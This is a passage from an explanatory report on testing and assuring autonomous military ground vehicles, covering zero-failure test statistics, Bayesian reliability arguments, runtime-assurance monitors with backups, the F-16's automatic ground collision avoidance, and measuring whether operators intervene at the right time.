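For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 clean trips. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the answer at 95% confidence is close to 3 / p. A target of one failure in a million hours therefore requires about three million clean hours, which would take one vehicle running day and night 342 years, or a hundred vehicles nearly three and a half.

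Testers can also use the formula to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability from the number of sorties flown. After 100 sorties without a failure, that limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup>, or about 3%, at 95% confidence. A programme that reports "100 sorties without incident" has therefore shown only that the function probably fails less than once in 33 sorties.

Showing that the supply vehicle meets its target of one accident in three million trips would take about nine million trips without an accident, thirty times as many as the whole fleet will make in its life. Whatever the fleet's size, a target that allows a one-in-ten chance of an accident over the fleet's life needs about thirty fleet lifetimes of accident-free testing.

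In this classical sense, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It does not mean a 95% probability that the system meets its target, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

The vehicle also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing the test. A vehicle that fails on average once in a thousand trips has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trips without failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740 trips to support the same claim.

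### Enemies, new theatres and updates

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions occur in the same proportions as in use, and the software stays the same. Military use can break all three assumptions.

Test trials may not be independent even when no enemy is involved. Suppose testers make 100 trips a day for 30 days, and the detector's failures depend almost entirely on the day's weather. The 3,000 trips then amount to only about 30 independent trials. If no failures occur, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5% at 95% confidence.

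Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this kind of dependence by letting one failure change the chance that the next run fails. In a later study of a self-driving car's safety monitor, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. Once they allowed some doubt about that assumption, the confidence they could guarantee rose at first with the number of clean runs, then eventually fell towards zero, because a very long clean record began to look like a sign of unusually easy conditions.

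An enemy can deliberately make failures dependent on one another. If enemy soldiers notice that the detector fails in white smoke, they can use white smoke against every convoy, and failures that were rare in testing will come one after another. The failure-free test trips put no bound on the failure rate under those conditions, because no enemy was choosing the conditions during testing.

A new theatre changes how often a system meets each condition, so a clean record in the desert is weak evidence of safety in a snow-covered forest. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because there was no known way to measure how much stress an environment puts on software.

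An update produces a different function, so without further evidence the trip count restarts at zero. A programme that needs three months for its 2,995 trips and receives new software every month will never finish. Repairs after a failed test raise the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can add a new fault and could make the software worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

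Testers also have to recognise failures, which can be difficult because, as Chizek notes in *Autonomous System V&V*, a given test may have no single correct behaviour. The type of failure matters too, and a log that contains only the word "failure" doesn't show whether the vehicle braked for a shadow or missed a soldier. Salako and Muhammad found that ignoring the type made no difference as long as there were no failures. After one failure, however, an analysis that ignored it could underestimate the number of further failure-free runs needed by a factor of about a thousand, even with deliberately cautious assumptions.

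### Ten conditions at five levels

A failure rate is an average, so it can be low even if the function nearly always fails under a particular combination of conditions. Suppose ten conditions affect the detector, including light, rain, vegetation, speed and the person's posture, and testers divide each into five levels. That gives 9,765,625 (5<sup>10</sup>) combinations. At ten minutes per run, testing each one once would take about 186 years.

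Pairwise designs greatly reduce this number. Testers choose the runs so that every level of each condition occurs at least once with every level of every other condition. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with 25 combinations of levels each, or 1,125 combinations in total. Each run covers 45 of these, so a design needs at least 25 runs, and a practical one has a few dozen. Fifty runs would take just over eight hours.

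Such a design finds failures that depend on one or two conditions, if they occur every time those conditions are present. It can miss failures that need three. Suppose the detector fails only when a soldier is lying down, the grass is tall and the sun is low. The design includes each pair of these conditions, but the three pairs may be in separate runs. Fifty runs can cover at most 6,000 of the 15,000 possible combinations of three conditions.

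It also can't reveal anything about a condition that nobody listed, and it can miss failures that occur between two tested levels. In mechanical engineering, a part that survives a heavy load will usually survive a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini warn against applying this reasoning to software, where failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

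Pairwise runs can't count towards the 2,995 because their conditions don't occur in the same proportions as in use. Many combinations also occur only once, so a detector that misses one in ten soldiers lying in tall grass would pass a single run of that combination nine times out of ten. A programme needs coverage tests to look for the conditions in which the function fails, and trials with conditions in realistic proportions to estimate how often it fails.

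### Why testing alone can't show ultra-high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, gave one of two classic versions of the argument against relying on tests, both from 1993. It defines a system as ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so a test of one copy would take about 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

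They then examined two apparent solutions. One is to keep finding and repairing faults and to extrapolate the improvement. A trend fitted to one experimental program predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reported the same law of diminishing returns for a real command and control system. After 40 failures, its total testing time was 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Performance growth curves, one of the methods in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), can help a programme plan its testing, but they don't prevent diminishing returns.

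Redundancy doesn't avoid the need for this testing either. If three programs vote and each fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli found no good reason to assume independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough requires the same impossible amount of testing. The supply vehicle's laser scanner works on a different principle from its camera, which should reduce shared failures, but this alone doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates.

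Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as results arrive. An assessor with no prior knowledge who has seen t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure should put the chance of another t hours without one at t<sub>0</sub> / (t + t<sub>0</sub>). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two.

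Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement or give up measuring it by experiment, and found neither option "very appealing". In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) considered their earlier message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and pass criteria could be trusted. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence about it.

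The supply vehicle's target of about one failure in three million hours falls in Butler and Finelli's "moderate" band, short of their definition of ultrareliable. Even so, ordinary test driving can't show that the vehicle meets it.

### Counting what is known before the test

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials needed by counting earlier evidence. But few assessors can honestly state a complete distribution of beliefs about an unknown failure rate, so Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000", and the method uses the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

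Suppose the programme wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. With no failures, the least favourable case puts 90% of the belief at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in a thousand. The odds start at 9 to 1 in the vehicle's favour and have to reach 19 to 1. Each clean trial multiplies them by 0.9999 / 0.999, or about 1.0009, so the programme needs 830 trials. The number depends heavily on the starting belief:

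| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Zero-failure formula, no prior belief | 2,995 |

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car is a hundred times safer than humans, and 476 million if that confidence is 10%.

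The saving therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. The laser scanner might support such a belief for standing soldiers but not for those lying flat. For the learned detector itself, there is little evidence for such a belief because the rigor tasks are unfinished, and a sceptical assessor could require more trials than the classical formula gives.

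A development method's good track record doesn't help much either. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives about an 8% chance that the next project will fall short, even after ten successes in ten earlier projects. Strigini's *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) warns that even expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

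The same approach can carry evidence over to a new theatre or software version, but even a small doubt about whether the system is as safe there can add a lot of testing. Zhao and colleagues considered a car with 69 million clean miles in one city. If the assessor is certain that the car is no less safe in a second city, the car needs no further miles there. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. No number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the level in the assessor's original statement.

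### Staging the rare event

On most trips nobody steps in front of the supply vehicle, so most test trips don't show whether it would avoid hitting a person. Testers can instead stage the encounter on every run and correct for its real frequency. If a person gets in the way on one trip in 100, the vehicle can fail in one encounter in 30,000 and still meet a target of one accident in three million trips. Testers would need about 90,000 encounters with dummies without a failure, instead of nine million trips without an accident. At ten minutes per encounter, ten vehicles working eight hours a day would finish in a little over six months.

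This method is a form of importance sampling. Testers run rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then multiply each result by the situation's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the tests. Simulation makes these tests cheaper, and search programs can look for the worst situations.

The corrected estimate is accurate only if the frequencies are. If people get in the way on one trip in 20, the accident rate is five times the estimate, and the fleet's chance of at least one accident rises from about one in ten to about four in ten. The staged encounters also have to reproduce the real mix of posture, clothing, light and vegetation, and the estimate leaves out any situation that nobody thought to stage. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need fully specified prior beliefs, detailed records or validated models. Peacetime supply runs could provide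 some of this information, but an enemy can quickly change the frequencies.

### Lower targets where few people are exposed

A programme can also add protection outside the software so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that doesn't let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs to be safer than that, it must have separate protection. A monitor that stops the supply vehicle before it reaches a safety limit could provide similar protection.

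Keeping people away from the vehicle also reduces the testing needed. If the vehicle uses a closed road and meets a person on only one trip in 10,000, it can fail in one encounter in 300 and still meet its target. About 900 encounters without a failure, or 150 hours of testing, would then be enough. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that vehicles for restricted industrial or agricultural sites can have safety targets that testing can verify.

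This argument holds only if the restriction is followed throughout the vehicle's service. Soldiers take short cuts, and a commander under pressure may send the vehicle down an open road. The lower target then no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed.

If the programme accepts a higher accident risk instead of reducing exposure, someone with the authority must decide that the risk is worth taking. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe this as a socio-political decision about acceptable risk, and they prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove. The decision is easier to defend on a closed base, where the people at risk are mostly soldiers who need the supplies, than on a village road, where they are civilians who gain nothing from the delivery.

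## Bounding a function while it runs

Neither analysis nor testing can fully show that the supply vehicle's detector is safe. A programme can instead use runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor checks a complex function as it runs and switches to a verified backup before the system crosses a safety limit. The detector's mistakes are then acceptable as long as the monitor and backup prevent them from hurting anyone.

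In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal for the simplex architecture, in which a plain, reliable controller protects a high-performance one. In 2001 Lui Sha summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". The name "run time assurance" comes from a 2013 study at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

### Monitor, switch and backup

The standards body ASTM International publishes a detailed design, usually called F3269. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It replaced *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), which the Pentagon's 2021 guide cites. Both editions are about aircraft, so they apply to ground vehicles only by analogy, and ASTM warns that the design may not fit every use.

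In the 2021 edition, a complex function is any function that has not gone through aviation's accepted assurance process. In the supply vehicle, this is the detector together with the software that plans the route. Four other parts surround it, and engineers have to verify all of them:

- An input manager checks incoming data before the other parts use them. It would mark a compass heading of 400 degrees as invalid, and it might compare the speed measured at the tracks with the speed from satellite navigation.
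- A safety monitor compares the vehicle's behaviour, the complex function's commands or both with a threshold.
- A switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time, which the monitor selects.
- A recovery function is the backup. In this vehicle it could be a short routine that brakes in a straight line.

Designers set two limits. The vehicle must never cross the outer limit, which ASTM calls the predefined bounds, for example by touching a person. If it does, runtime assurance has failed. The inner limit is the monitor's trigger threshold, and crossing it hands control to the backup. The backup may then bring the vehicle back inside the threshold so that the complex function can resume, or it may only hold the vehicle between the two limits, which is also safe.

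The protection exists only where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. ASTM writes this coverage as an intersection of sets:

coverage = (R<sub>1</sub> ∪ R<sub>2</sub> ∪ …) ∩ (M<sub>1</sub> ∪ M<sub>2</sub> ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that one backup works, and each M is the equivalent set for one monitor. Suppose the laser scanner works in clear air and the braking routine works on slopes of up to 20 degrees. The vehicle then has coverage on those slopes in clear air, but not in fog or on steeper slopes. Engineers need to work out the coverage separately for each hazard, because a monitor that detects rollovers does not help prevent collisions. ASTM forbids using the system outside its coverage. Developers can close a gap in coverage by adding another monitor or backup, or they can narrow the vehicle's operating conditions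 to exclude the gap.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and the backup in runtime assurance need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. Under MIL-STD-882E, the supply vehicle's monitor would therefore need all the tasks for index 1, including code analysis. But these tasks are feasible for a short, hand-written rule. For example, "Brake if an obstacle is close and the vehicle is moving" needs only three tests for full condition coverage.

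ASTM intends the 2021 edition to allow upgrades to the complex function after certification with little change to the certification. A programme that gets a new detector every month could keep its evidence for the monitor, provided the monitor and the operating conditions stay the same. It would still have to check how often the new detector relies on the monitor, because a worse detector would need it more often.

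### When the vehicle has to brake

Suppose the supply vehicle is driving at 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres per hour. The monitor and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the vehicle then slows by 4 metres per second every second. For speed v, delay t, braking a and a margin m for errors in the scanner's distance reading, the monitor must act at a distance of:

d = vt + v<sup>2</sup> / 2a + m

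During the delay the vehicle covers 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 metres. Braking takes another 64 / 8 = 8 metres, so the vehicle needs 10.4 metres to stop. If the scanner can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the monitor must act when the scanner shows an obstacle 12.4 metres ahead.

Wet ground might halve the deceleration from 4 to 2 metres per second squared, which would double the braking distance to 16 metres. A detection half a second late adds 4 metres of travel. The last column shows how fast the vehicle would hit the obstacle if the threshold stayed at 12.4 metres and the scanner's reading were exact.

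| Conditions | Distance at which the monitor must act | Impact speed with a 12.4-metre threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dry ground, 0.3 s delay | 12.4 m | No impact |
| Wet ground, 0.3 s delay | 20.4 m | 4.9 m/s |
| Dry ground, 0.8 s delay | 16.4 m | 4.0 m/s |
| Wet ground, 0.8 s delay | 24.4 m | 6.3 m/s |

The monitor's code is the same in every row, but proving that it brakes at 12.4 metres would not protect a soldier when the ground is wet. The hard part of the verification is showing that the numbers in the rule are right. ASTM therefore requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

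A programme could fix the threshold at the worst case, 24.4 metres, but the vehicle would then brake on dry ground for objects it could easily avoid later. The programme could instead recalculate the threshold as conditions change, which ASTM allows. The monitor would then need a reliable estimate of the ground's grip, and engineers would have to verify that estimate too.

No threshold is large enough if an obstacle first appears within the vehicle's stopping distance. In the earlier example, a soldier stepped out from behind a truck 6 metres ahead of the vehicle, which was driving at 5 metres per second. With the same delay and dry-ground braking, the vehicle needs 4.6 metres to stop, so the monitor would stop it in time even if the scanner overestimated the distance by the full 2 metres. At 8 metres per second the vehicle needs 10.4 metres and would hit the soldier even if the monitor acted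 at once. To stop within 6 metres, it would have to pass parked trucks at no more than about 5.8 metres per second. The monitor therefore also has to limit speed according to how far ahead the scanner has a clear view.

### Deterministic checkpoints

The Pentagon's 2021 guide counts runtime assurance as a type of "deterministic checkpoint", its term for a point at which a person or software reviews the autonomous function's planned action and either approves it or steps in.

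Calling a human check deterministic is a little misleading, because two operators may judge the same plan differently. The Department of Defense bases its case for verification on checkpoints in deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can verify and validate such software even if they can't do so for the function it checks.

For autonomous functions that affect safety, the guide recommends operator approval or oversight and three kinds of limit, as appropriate to the risk. Where a person can't approve or oversee the function, it recommends considering checkpoints to enforce the limits. For the supply vehicle, they could look like this:

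- Duration: the vehicle may steer itself for 20 minutes before an operator has to renew its permission.
- Space: it must stay within 10 metres of the approved route.
- Dynamic control: it may not drive faster than 8 metres per second or turn sharply enough to roll over.

A checkpoint for the last limit can check the plan before the vehicle moves. A turn of radius r at speed v produces a sideways acceleration of v<sup>2</sup> / r. If the loaded vehicle is stable up to 4 metres per second squared, a planned turn with a radius of 10 metres at 8 metres per second is too sharp because it would produce 6.4 metres per second squared. The checkpoint could reject the plan or lower the speed to 6.3 metres per second. The guide gives stability checks on a ground vehicle as an example and suggests running them on a different processor from the navigation software, so that a fault in one does not corrupt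 the other.

Checkpoints can also detect that a function has become too slow. If the route planner normally produces a new path ten times a second and then takes two seconds to produce one, the last path may now lead towards someone who has moved since it was planned. The guide suggests checking this rate and having an alternative action ready.

### Learning mode

These limits are set on the assumption that the function inside them will not change, or that they will still hold if it does. A vehicle that learns in service can break this assumption, so the guide calls for operators to be able to switch learning mode off. For this to work, designers have to isolate the learning software well enough that turning it off leaves the validated behaviour intact.

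The guide is less strict about learning during a mission than its precept suggests. In one passage, the vehicle "must not be able to" act on newly learned behaviour until someone has validated it. A few paragraphs later, the vehicle may do so if learning mode is on, and whether to leave it on depends on weighing the value to the mission against the risk of using unvalidated logic. The precept covers only changes that affect safety functions. Together, the passages would let the supply vehicle learn which track is less muddy and use that at once, but not learn a new way of recognising people.

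That distinction is hard to apply, because a less muddy track may also run past a field kitchen, where the vehicle meets more people. The Department of Defense's partial answer is to keep learned behaviour within limits that are defined, deterministic and verifiable. For example, the vehicle can learn freely which track to take if a safety officer has approved every track it may choose. The guide also mentions validating new behaviour in real time, during the mission. This would require a method that works within seconds, and engineers don't yet have an accepted method that can validate learned behaviour even in months.

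Collecting data in service and learning from them afterwards is safer. In the guide's example, sensors on a crewed vehicle gather data for a future unmanned vehicle's pedestrian detector. Engineers can then train the detector, test it and install the same version on every vehicle.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), since 2014. ASTM uses it as a worked example in which the complex function is the pilot, who is licensed but may on rare occasions be disoriented or unconscious. The system tracks the aircraft's state and leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent. An autopilot then flies a recovery manoeuvre, and the pilot gets control back once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

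Service to America Medals describes a case in which an F-16 was in a 55-degree dive and its pilot did not respond to an instructor's shouts over the radio. The system rolled the aircraft and raised its nose as the pilot was regaining consciousness. Popular Science quotes the Air Force Safety Center on two rescues in which the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but too late to have prevented a crash on their own.

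The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. DefenceTalk reported a projection, made before the system entered service, that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. The system has already saved more people than projected.

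Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, or about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths. The list of rescues can't confirm this claim, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. Judging how much the system disrupts pilots would require the number of unnecessary pull-ups.

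The rescues are still strong evidence that a monitor and a backup can work in combat aircraft for years. But the F-16's problem suits the method unusually well. The ground doesn't move, the danger depends on the aircraft's position and motion, and the aircraft can usually escape into open sky. The supply vehicle has to avoid moving people who aren't on any map. The complex function in the F-16 is also a trained human, so the rescues provide little evidence of how often a backup would have to take over from a learned function.

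Even this favourable case took a long time. According to the U.S. Air Force, the development programme began in 2007, seven years before the first aircraft in service had the system. Fabara reports in *Keeping the warfighter safe* that testing was continuing more than 25 years after the Pentagon, NASA and Lockheed Martin began working together. The U.S. Air Force says the test team also checks fixes for problems found in the field.

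Nagarajan and colleagues describe only experimental examples for learned functions. In one, an aircraft's controller used a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differed from the design model, with a human safety pilot as the backup. Another is a German feasibility study for a cargo drone, in which a monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated area.

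### Faults that affect both the function and its monitor

A monitor is useful only if it works when the complex function fails. One splash of mud may cover both the supply vehicle's camera and its laser scanner, and both sensors may miss a soldier lying in tall grass.

This affects how much testing is needed. The vehicle in the previous section could fail in one encounter in 30,000 and still meet its target, and showing that it does would take about 90,000 staged encounters. Suppose the detector mishandles one encounter in 100. The monitor could then fail in one in 300 of those cases with the target still met, so about 900 tests of the monitor without a failure would seem to be enough.

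But the one in 300 applies only to the encounters that the detector mishandles. To collect 900 of these by running the detector, testers would need about 90,000 encounters, so they would save nothing. They can switch the detector off and test the monitor alone, but the result applies to the two together only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the detector does. The saving therefore depends on the two failing independently, and Butler and Finelli found no good reason to assume that separately written programs do.

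Engineers can strengthen the case for independence. ASTM allows several monitors with different methods and inputs, and requires designers to ensure that the system detects and handles failures of its own parts. For example, if the scanner sends no data for a fifth of a second, the vehicle can slow down as if there were an obstacle. The Department of Defense recommends reducing common causes of failure and suggests that the operator's abort command may need a separate path. None of these measures detects the error when a sensor produces a plausible picture without the soldier in it. Catching that error requires another sensor that can detect the soldier, such as a thermal camera, and tests with people lying down.

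A programme can also undermine runtime assurance by making the monitor too complex. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the function, but adds that machine learning may help to detect anomalies. If the wrapper depends on a learned anomaly detector, engineers have to verify a second learned function, which a simple monitor was meant to avoid.

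### Targets have no stopping distance

The braking rule works because engineers can calculate a safe limit from measured distance and speed. No similar measurement separates a combatant from a farmer carrying a shovel. Software could wrongly mark the farmer as a target while every sensor works and every reading stays within its limits. The 2025 guidebook lists the difficulty of defining safety boundaries as a drawback of runtime assurance, and target recognition may have no boundary that a simple monitor can check.

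Engineers respond by limiting the consequences. A monitor can stop the gun from firing outside an approved area or time window, or when it points towards friendly troops. Under the 2021 guide, autonomous software should select and engage only targets that an authorised person has defined beforehand, and that authorisation should expire after a time that suits the mission. Software may recommend human targets, but an operator must make the final decision. These limits would prevent many wrong shots, but not a shot at a farmer who is in the approved area during the time window.

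The guide also proposes rejecting any output outside the model's "confidence boundaries" and passing the decision to a person. This helps when the model's confidence is low, but a learned classifier can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, especially in conditions unlike its training data. The guide warns that unknown shifts in the data may make predictions unsafe. Under ASTM's rule, the system does not cover a hazard that no monitor can detect. The remaining safeguard for target selection is a human operator, who needs information other than the software's mark on the screen.

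### When stopping is dangerous

The supply vehicle can nearly always stop safely at a depot, but stopping on a road under fire can block the convoy behind it. An enemy who learns that the vehicle stops for anything taller than 30 centimetres could also halt it with a cardboard box.

The 2021 guide covers part of this. Designers can prepare several safe states, partly from settings that the operator enters before the mission. In one of the guide's examples, a ground vehicle that loses its command signal drives back to a preset point at reduced speed, using sensors to detect obstacles behind it. In another, a steering cable snapped on an unmanned boat, and a poorly chosen preset safe state left the boat spinning until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative.

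ASTM likewise allows several recovery functions and requires a priority scheme for choosing among them, such as taking the one with the lowest risk. But each additional backup needs its own verification, and the lowest-risk choice can depend on facts that no simple monitor can measure, as when a soldier is lying ahead and the convoy is under fire. Nagarajan and colleagues list the choice between several monitors and backups as a problem for further research. For now, a programme can keep the monitor simple by letting a commander choose the response for each part of the route in advance, though that choice may be wrong by the time the vehicle gets there.

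### False alarms

If people get in the way on one trip in 100 and the detector mishandles one encounter in 100, the monitor has to stop the vehicle on one trip in 10,000. If the monitor also brakes needlessly on one trip in ten, for tall grass or blowing dust, there would be 1,000 false stops for every necessary one. Over its 3,000 trips, a single vehicle would make about 300 false stops and probably no necessary ones, so its crew would have good reason to think the monitor useless. If they switched it off, the vehicle would hit someone about once in 10,000 trips, 300 times as often as the target allows.

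According to the U.S. Air Force, Auto GCAS was designed to improve safety without getting in the pilot's way or reducing the aircraft's performance. It acts only when a crash is imminent, which limits interference because a pilot flying low on purpose will usually have turned away by then. Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override the system.

A late trigger leaves less room for error, so it only works if engineers know the vehicle's braking well. The supply vehicle could instead respond in two steps, slowing to 5 metres per second when the scanner first shows something ahead. This cuts the distance at which it must brake from 12.4 to 6.6 metres on dry ground. Many false alarms would then delay the vehicle by a few seconds instead of stopping it. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate in the specification and preventing rapid switching between the function and its backup.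 The vehicle could avoid such switching by returning control to the function only after the path has been clear for several seconds.

Designers could also replace the off switch with an override that lasts for one obstacle and leaves a record. A crew could then push through the cardboard box without losing protection for the rest of the trip, and the safety office could use the records to find where the threshold is wrong.

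## Validating a function through warranted trust

The 2018 gap assessment lists "trust based validation" as an example of the new methods that autonomous functions need, without defining it. The phrase could cover several approaches, and the slides don't show which, if any, the team had in mind. Testers could check whether operators rely on a function when they should and step in when they shouldn't rely on it. They could collect evidence that the function is trustworthy. Or an authority could approve the function for one task at a time, much as a commanding officer qualifies a pilot.

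### Trust and trustworthiness

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense treats trust as a personal attitude that varies with experience, training and personality. Trustworthiness is a feature of the system, and testers can measure it more objectively. A trustworthy system must first of all perform well. It must also be safe, secure, reliable and understandable, and it should report problems it can't handle.

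A crew can trust a function more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. A crew that has seen the supply vehicle stop for people 50 times may no longer watch the screen, even though the detector misses soldiers lying in tall grass. Another crew, annoyed by needless stops, may steer by remote control in conditions where the detector does better than they do. Strausberger (2017), in *T&E of Autonomous Systems*, calls these errors overtrust and distrust and argues that test plans have to cover both.

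Strausberger, of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, also recommends working out beforehand who depends on the machine and how. In a convoy of autonomous trucks behind a crewed one, the crew depends closely on the trucks. Pedestrians, other drivers and the soldiers at the supply point have no control over the trucks but still have to judge what they will do. A test that covers only the operator therefore leaves out the people the trucks are most likely to hit.

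The same flaw can cause some people to trust software too little and others to trust it too much. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an imaginary assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If the controllers can't understand its advice in time, some may start to ignore it even when it is right, while others may accept it without understanding it. The paper's method is to list every point at which person and software exchange information and ask what could go wrong there, such as advice that keeps changing. This can help testers choose which situations to stage, but the paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how often people make either mistake.

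### Do operators step in at the right time?

Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, propose a method with two parts. The first is transparency, which should give the designer, the tester and the user a shared understanding of the system's intent and the information it has about its surroundings. They name six things people need to understand. The right-hand column applies them to the supply vehicle.

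| What people need to understand | What the supply vehicle might show them |
|---|---|
| Goals | The delivery point and the deadline |
| Social intent | That it gives way to people on foot, even when it is late |
| Awareness of context | The people and obstacles it has detected, drawn over the camera image |
| Limits on the task | A warning that the detector performs poorly in tall grass |
| Analytical basis | Why it chose the left-hand track |
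| Orientation towards the team | Which decisions it leaves to the operator |

The second part is scenario-based training, in which people work with the system in many situations that exercise its whole range of behaviour. Testers analyse whether the system follows the principles its developers coded into it. If one principle is that the system must give way to people, the scenarios might include a soldier crossing the road while the delivery is late and the convoy is under fire.

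This suits a function that follows written rules, because the display can show the rule that produced the decision. A learned detector has no such rule, and an explanation generated for the operator may sound right without giving the actual cause. The warning about tall grass can appear only if someone has already discovered the weakness. The vehicle can also give way to every person it detects, as its principle requires, and still drive over and kill someone it failed to detect.

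Finding out whether transparency and training lead people to rely on the vehicle correctly requires an experiment. A questionnaire is not enough, because someone can report moderate trust and still fail to press the stop button. The Department of Defense likewise wants more than surveys of users' opinions.

Suppose testers stage 200 runs, and in 20 of them the vehicle would hit a dummy if nobody intervened. The operators intervene in 12 of these unsafe runs and in 9 of the 180 safe ones. They have judged 183 runs correctly, or 91.5%, but an operator who never intervened would have scored 90%. They also missed 8 of the 20 unsafe runs, or 40%.

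The next table adds three more invented groups. One has a reassuring new display, one has orders to step in at the slightest doubt, and one never intervenes.

| Operators | Interventions in 20 unsafe runs | Interventions in 180 safe runs | Runs judged correctly | Unsafe runs missed | Discrimination, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 12 | 9 | 91.5% | 40% | 1.9 |
| With reassuring display | 6 | 1 | 92.5% | 70% | 2.0 |
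| Told to step in when in doubt | 17 | 36 | 80.5% | 15% | 1.9 |
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% | Undefined |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they act. It converts each intervention rate into a position on a bell curve (z) and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(intervention rate in unsafe runs) − z(intervention rate in safe runs)

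For the original group, this is z(0.60) − z(0.05), or 0.25 + 1.64, which is about 1.9. The calculation assumes that the operators' impressions of safe and unsafe runs follow bell curves of equal width.

The three groups that intervene recognise danger about equally well but differ in how readily they act on it. The display makes people more relaxed but no more perceptive, and it produces the best overall score despite a 70% miss rate. The cautious group has the worst overall score and misses the fewest unsafe runs, but its 36 needless stops would soon tempt a crew to switch something off. A programme therefore has to limit missed dangers and needless interventions separately, and should set both limits before the test.

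It also needs many more unsafe runs. With 8 misses in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 19% to 64%, even if the runs are independent. They probably aren't, since one inattentive operator may account for most of the misses. If a better display would cut the miss rate from 40% to 20%, the programme needs about 82 unsafe runs with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With one unsafe run in ten, that is about 1,640 runs in all.

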